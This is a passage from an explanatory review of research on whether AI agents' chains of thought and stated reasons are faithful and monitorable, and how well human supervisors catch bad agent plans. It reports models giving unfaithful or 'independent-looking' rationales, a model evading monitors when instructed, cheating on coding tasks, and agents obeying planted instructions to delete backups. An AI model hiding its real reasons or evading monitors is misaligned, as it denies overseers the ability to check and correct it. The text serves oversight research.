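Planted hints may also become less useful as models learn to ignore them. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 used these hints much less than earlier models, which made Anthropic's existing tests less informative. However, the post disputes that the method has stopped working.

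*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without using hints, by looking for contradictions in their reasoning on ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments was probably made to support an answer the model had reached some other way. In the study, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely so.

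### Poker players who state their rule

An agent moves from a reason to a decision and then from the decision to an action, so an exam question is a poor model of its work. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined the two steps separately in language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Each model had to write its decision on a marked line before it acted. The action contradicted the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

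A cruder method had put the figure at 22% to 26% for the two models it could be used on. It inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning and often got it wrong, because a player might mention calling before deciding to raise. Anyone who wants to compare what an agent does with what it said it would do should therefore have it state its decision in a fixed format.

The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. Players had to write down their chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and their decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and a price of 16.7%. The rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than five percentage points, but Haiku called, the more cautious move. Haiku broke its rule in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. All but one of Haiku's 218 errors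 were too cautious. In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

Wang describes this as the agent failing to apply a rule it had stated. But the rule was part of the instructions, so writing it down does not show that the model had adopted it as a reason. In the hand above, Haiku also wrote that its cards were too marginal to justify a raise. That may be closer to the real reason, and a supervisor who read only the line with the rule would have missed it.

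The low contradiction rates are encouraging for next-step reports, since these agents nearly always did what they had just announced. But they announced only a single move, immediately before making it. An agent carrying out a step of a longer plan has more room to depart from the plan, as the agents in Magentic-UI often did. A match between announcement and action also doesn't show why the agent acted, because an agent can do what it announced for a reason it never gave.

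### Reading the chain of thought anyway

A chain of thought can be useful without being fully faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, argues for monitoring it. The aim is monitorability, a lower standard than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can tell from it whether the agent is doing something it shouldn't.

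They give two reasons to expect this. First, models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes information through a fixed series of layers each time it produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it out and reads it again. Long reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text. Second, models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. For example, agents that fell for malicious instructions have written thoughts such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

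Only the first reason gives much assurance, and it doesn't cover every harmful action. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous tasks need little reasoning. For example, an agent can delete 212 backups with one command, though it may need pages of text to plan a long act of sabotage.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the first reason directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles too complex for the models to use without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with these clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue. The models were not reliably faithful by a stricter standard, which required them to mention the clue, even when the clues were complex.

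METR also had another model read the chains without telling it whether there had been a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without one. It did almost as well with clues simple enough to use without any written reasoning. This is strong evidence that an unfaithful chain can still be informative, but the task suited the detector. It was looking for a known kind of behaviour, and an answer that appears without a proper solution stands out in a hard maths problem. It is harder to notice that an agent has no good grounds for preferring one courier.

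The false alarms also matter if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the detector does as well as in METR's test. In 100,000 actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so a supervisor would have to review nearly 40 flagged actions for each harmful one.

### Shorter chains in newer models

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability "fragile" because developers could lose it without meaning to. Training that rewards only correct results gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good even when it doesn't reflect how the model decided. They make no recommendation on whether to show users a model's reasoning, because complaints could push developers to make the text more presentable. New designs might also let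 models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Researchers have therefore begun to measure monitorability in its own right. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate two aspects of it, legibility (roughly, how easily a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version that drafts whole blocks of text at once. The two were about equally monitorable, although the new version wrote shorter chains. The similarity may be partly because the new version still produced the blocks one after another. The researchers also suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text doesn't show.

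The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned but less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions were about whether a planted change had influenced Astra's answer, some about which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, and some about a property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a coding task.

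The second model did worse with Astra's chains than with Sol's at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some empty or nearly so, and it mostly closed when Astra wrote more. The gap remained in two tests, one about destructive actions. A planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This is the same problem as the courier's free van, but here it occurs in a current model and involves the kind of action a supervisor most needs to understand.

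When the second model saw only actions and final answers, however, it judged Astra's more accurately than Sol's. On one set of health questions, this was because Astra's answers mentioned the planted change more often. A chain of thought therefore does not always reveal more than the report. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so part of the gap in the chains could also be due to Sol finding its own style easier to read. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

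A change in model design could leave even less reasoning for people to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

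### Checking a reason without trusting the agent

A supervisor who can't be sure that a report is faithful can still check some of what it states. How much she can check depends on what the reason refers to. An enabling condition is usually a claim about the world, and a next step is a claim about what the agent will do. A parent goal or a valuing is a claim about the agent itself, and a language model agent has no stored goals or preferences to check it against. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and the request to delete the backups shows how far it holds:

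| Stated reason | What the supervisor can check | What she can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Parent goal: empty the archive account | Whether emptying it would cut costs | Whether the agent is pursuing that goal |
| Enabling condition: no restores in 400 days | Restore logs, the provider's records, colleagues' recollections | Whether the agent would delete the files anyway |
| Next step: close the account | The account's status and the later log | Anything the agent has not yet done |
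| Valuing: saving £140 a month matters more than keeping the files | The price of each option | Whether the agent weighed them that way |

The enabling condition is the easiest to verify, but only if she uses a different source from the agent. The agent's log is missing a restore that a colleague ran in March, so relying on it would lead her to the same mistake. She would have to ask her colleagues or look at the provider's records.

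Checking the agent's stated next step against the log works well for ordinary tasks, but here the check comes too late, because the backups are gone by the time the log records that the agent has closed the account. The supervisor can instead approve the deletion and withhold permission to close the account, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent telling the truth about its next step.

A supervisor can partly check an agent's stated goals and value judgments, because they often rest on facts, such as how long the company has already paid for the account and what each option costs. If the agent's facts are wrong, the supervisor has grounds to refuse, whatever the agent's actual goal was.

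An agent can report a true reason that had nothing to do with its action. Suppose the agent deleted old backups because of an instruction in a file it had read. The log might still show no restores, the prices might be right, and the agent might close the account as announced. Every check in the table would pass without revealing the instruction.

Finding that kind of influence requires changing the situation and running the agent again, preferably on a copy of the account. If the agent still proposes the deletion when the log shows a restore last week, the stated condition was not needed to produce the proposal. If it drops the proposal when the file is removed, the instruction probably mattered. A language model agent can act differently from one run to the next, so each version has to be run several times. An organisation could do this before deploying the agent, but a supervisor with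 a request waiting for approval usually can't. The method also finds only the influences that someone thinks to vary.

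## What reported reasons do for a supervisor's decisions

A supervisor has to approve or refuse a request even if she can't tell whether the stated reasons led to it. The studies of coffee, pancakes and household robots asked people which reasons they preferred or found useful. To learn whether reasons help her supervise, researchers have to show people good and bad plans and count how often those people can tell which is which.

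### What to count

The two basic measures are how many bad plans the supervisor catches and how many good plans she wrongly blocks. Researchers need both, because a supervisor could catch every bad plan by refusing all plans. They also record how long people take and how demanding they find the task. To measure demand, they often use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Some also test situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. For example, they might ask an operator where a robot is heading.

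Trust is a poor substitute for these measures, because a supervisor should not trust a bad plan. Researchers call trust calibrated when people trust correct work and distrust faulty work.

A report can raise trust while weakening supervision. In an invented example, a supervisor reviews 100 plans that list only the steps, then 100 that also give reasons. Each batch contains 10 bad plans.

| | Steps only | Steps and reasons |
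|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Bad plans caught (of 10) | 7 | 4 |
| Good plans wrongly blocked (of 90) | 9 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 88 | 92 |
| Plans approved (of 100) | 84 | 94 |

With reasons, the supervisor approves six bad plans instead of three, but she blocks seven fewer good ones, so she makes four fewer mistakes overall. But if approving a bad plan does more than about 2.3 times (7 ÷ 3) as much damage as blocking a good one, she does better without the reasons.

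The supervisor's approval rate rises from 84% to 94%, but an organisation that saw only this figure couldn't tell whether she had become a better judge or had stopped reading.

### Three levels of transparency

Military researchers were measuring how reported reasons affect supervisors' decisions before language model agents existed. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which divides what an agent should tell its operator into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains that the model draws on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) approach and on Endsley's theory of situation awareness.

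| Level | What the agent reports | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and plans | Parent goal (G+1) |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considered | Enabling condition (B+1) |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects, their likelihood and its uncertainty | Next step (Gnext) |

The labels fit only loosely. Level 1 includes the agent's plan, so it covers the next step as well as the goal. Level 2 can include a valuing, since an agent may reason by weighing one option against another.

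Level 3 fits the goal-plan tree worst. A next step is what the agent intends to do, while a projected outcome is what it expects to happen, whether or not it intends it. When the agent in the customer records example blocks new orders, its next step is to transfer the data, but the projected outcome is that the shop will sell nothing for two hours. Level 3 can therefore include side effects that the tree leaves out. The tree also can't represent uncertainty, because each condition in it either holds or doesn't.

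### Operators of unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested how an agent's transparency affects decisions in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles of different types, and an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. They each completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's first choice was wrong in nine missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports, so someone who always accepted it would have been right in only 15.

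Participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable as its transparency increased. Their workload and response times did not increase. This is better evidence for reporting reasons than a preference survey would be, because participants had to choose a plan and the agent's advice was sometimes wrong.

But the conditions were favourable. The agent erred in more than a third of missions, so participants had good reason to check it. The errors also involved information from outside the agent, which a person could compare with the agent's reasoning. The 2018 paper illustrates this benefit with an agent that plans around constraints x, y and z. An operator who knows that z no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it, but only if the agent has revealed that it considered z.

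The same paper describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. The display showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, or all three with uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with the third version than with the second, and predicted its future state better with the third than with either of the first two. They also trusted it more, with no measurable increase in workload. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

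Predictions may have helped people understand the robot's reasoning because knowing what a robot expects to gain or use up makes its priorities easier to see. The display's level 2 also contained little reasoning. It showed the robot's top "motivator", such as saving time or resources, which is closer to a valuing than to an enabling condition. Participants were looking out for threats, not deciding whether to let the robot proceed, so the experiment shows that they understood the robot better but not that they could supervise it better.

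Other experiments had less consistent results. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies and concluded that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved operators' performance. This information did not seem to affect their workload or response time. However, in two papers by Wright and colleagues, performance got worse with additional information, so the highest level of transparency was not always the best.

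Wright and colleagues studied RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy. In earlier research, operators became complacent and accepted RoboLeader's decisions too readily when it was highly autonomous, so later experiments varied how much of its reasoning it reported to test whether this would reduce complacency.

Studies also disagree about the effects of reporting uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the agent reported its uncertainty. But Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty information did not increase trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another interface for unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better.

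Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, found a similar gap between opinions and performance. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 46 people led a team that included an agent. For some, the agent used the explanation styles that people in an earlier survey had ranked best for a team leader in each situation, while for the others it picked styles at random. The matched explanations significantly increased trust, satisfaction and how well people felt they understood the agent, but Kap found no such advantage in team performance or situation awareness. The small sample means the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason not to choose a supervisor's reports from rankings alone.

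### Approving a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people judge plans by a language model agent. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. The study divided its 248 participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could review and change each action as the agent carried it out. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

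Participants in two of the groups couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones. On average, they trusted 87% of the correct plans and the same share of the flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

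The clearest case was the currency task, which required two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the program could turn each step into only one action, so it left out a transaction. None of the people who had to use this plan got a correct result, although between 80% and 89% of them had trusted it. The onboarding tutorial explained the one-action limit, but someone who had forgotten it would see nothing wrong with the plan.

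For the other two flawed plans, people's trust was less misplaced than it seems. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as miscalibrated whenever the plan scored below 5 out of 5. But when the agent carried out the flawed credit card plan without any help, it produced the correct result 78% of the time. The plan for Japan scored 5 but succeeded only 6% of the time, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A good reason for approving a plan may therefore not help a supervisor decide whether to approve what the agent does with it.

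Participants who could change things sometimes made them worse:

| Task | What people could change | Correct results without this | Correct results with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | The plan | 0% | 10% |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | The plan | 95% | 75% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | Each action | 6% | 23% |

The alarm task shows that a supervisor can do harm by interfering with a good plan. Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while reviewing actions increased effort. People who took part in either stage were less confident about that stage.

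The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining ones might not be easier to catch, since people tend to check less after a run of good results. The study also didn't vary the agent's reasons. Its plans were lists of steps with details, so the results show how little people can learn from a tidy sequence of next steps, but not whether reporting an enabling condition or a valuing would have helped.

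### Checking what an agent has done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked traces from Magentic-UI, the prototype in which users approve a plan before work starts. These traces include the agent's actions, its reasons and the pages it visited.

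In the first, people used the prototype for three tasks at once. They and the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Many people looked mainly at the final answer and checked the trace only if something seemed wrong.

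The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that someone buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
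|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart helped make it seem so by showing a sensible sequence of steps, but it didn't show whether the agent had carried out each one properly. People could compare the specification with the task. Its requirements state the parent goal, and its assumptions resemble enabling conditions or one side of a valuing.

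This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing kinds of reason by how well people catch errors. But each summary came with its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to check. The best and worst summaries also differed by only six judgements out of 23.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements, assumptions, highlighted evidence and links to the ordinary trace. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows:

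| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers wrongly rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. It rose only because people stopped rejecting correct answers, and they caught no more wrong answers than before. They were also more confident when they were wrong, although the size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 such judgements for each display.

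One possible cause is the green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met. The researchers filled in the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to believe it had met it. The display may have reported the agent's belief accurately and still made the mistake harder to notice. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

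### Confidence and approval habits

A sign that the work succeeded can also come from outside the agent, such as a passed automatic check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not prove the code was correct.

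Participants fixed 28 of 71 such hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so a supervisor's confidence is weak evidence that she has checked properly. If an agent reported "I want to hand over the code because it passed the checks", the enabling condition would be true and easy to verify, but it wouldn't be a good enough reason to approve the handover.

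Time spent on the task distinguished the two outcomes much better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, but people also typed for a smaller share of the time in those tasks, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

Knowledge of the job seemed to help people fix the hidden defects. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of them and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who seldom did.

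A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the tasks differed, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. It is consistent with what some of the 12 people interviewed in an earlier round described. One began by examining the AI's work, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

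Professional developers seem to work in much the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises such interviews as showing that developers check selected parts and rely on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. Most of the 17 worked for one technology company and gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are relatively easy to check afterwards. These habits may work less well for an agent that runs all night.

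An agent that asks for approval too often may also cause consent fatigue, in which people approve requests just to get through them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends experiments that vary when an agent asks and what its request contains. These experiments would measure consent fatigue, errors caught and the quality of approvals. Logs of how often users approve, interrupt or skip requests can't replace such experiments, because the logs don't usually record which requests deserved approval.

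### Better checks or unearned confidence

The case for giving more reasons is strongest when the supervisor knows something the agent doesn't, as in the experiment with unmanned vehicles. If the agent reports that it believes no one has restored any of the old backups, a supervisor who knows that a colleague restored one will see why that matters.

The argument against reporting reasons is that most of them reassure the supervisor. A bad plan can come with several sensible reasons, and each one gives the supervisor something to agree with. For example, people who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI cited its reasonable process. However, giving more reasons can also lower confidence, as Winikoff's full explanations sometimes did.

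Both sides can be right, because reasons differ in what they let a supervisor check. A supervisor who reads "I assumed you are not a Washington resident" can compare that assumption with what she knows. "I visited the aquarium's website and then compared the prices" describes a sensible procedure, but she has to open the trace to find out whether the agent carried it out properly. If a longer report adds only statements of the second kind, she has more to read but little that she could object to.

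The findings on workload conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Operators of unmanned vehicles reported no extra work when their displays gave them more information to read, while in the study by He and colleagues, workload rose when people had to intervene by editing plans or reviewing actions. Reading can also add work, however. The 2018 paper mentions an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about a sensor's accuracy helped people classify targets but also slowed them and increased their workload. The displays in the robotic mule experiment used simple icons, and a supervisor reading pages of text would probably have more to do.

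Few of these results show which reason an agent should report, because most experiments varied something else:

| Experiment | What differed | What this can show about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles and robotic mule | Displays with more levels of transparency | The effect of adding information, but not of each level by itself |
| Search and rescue (Kap) | Matched or random explanation styles | Whether matching helps, but not which reason does |
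| Three summaries (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Steps, justifications, or requirements and assumptions | Possible differences between kinds of content, mixed with differences between tasks |
| New display (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | An ordinary trace or one with several additions | The effect of the additions together |
| Everyday tasks (He and colleagues) | Whether people could edit plans or change actions | Nothing about kinds of reason |
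| Hidden defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Whether the code was wrong and whether the checks revealed it | Nothing about kinds of reason |

Researchers could separate the effects of these reasons by giving different groups the same requests and showing each group only one kind of reason, either a parent goal, an enabling condition, a next step or a valuing. Some requests would be bad, and the planted errors would vary so that no single kind of reason exposed them all. The experiment would need to be much larger than those on traces. Each group would have to judge about 170 bad requests to give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share caught, and more if each person judged several. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 for each display.
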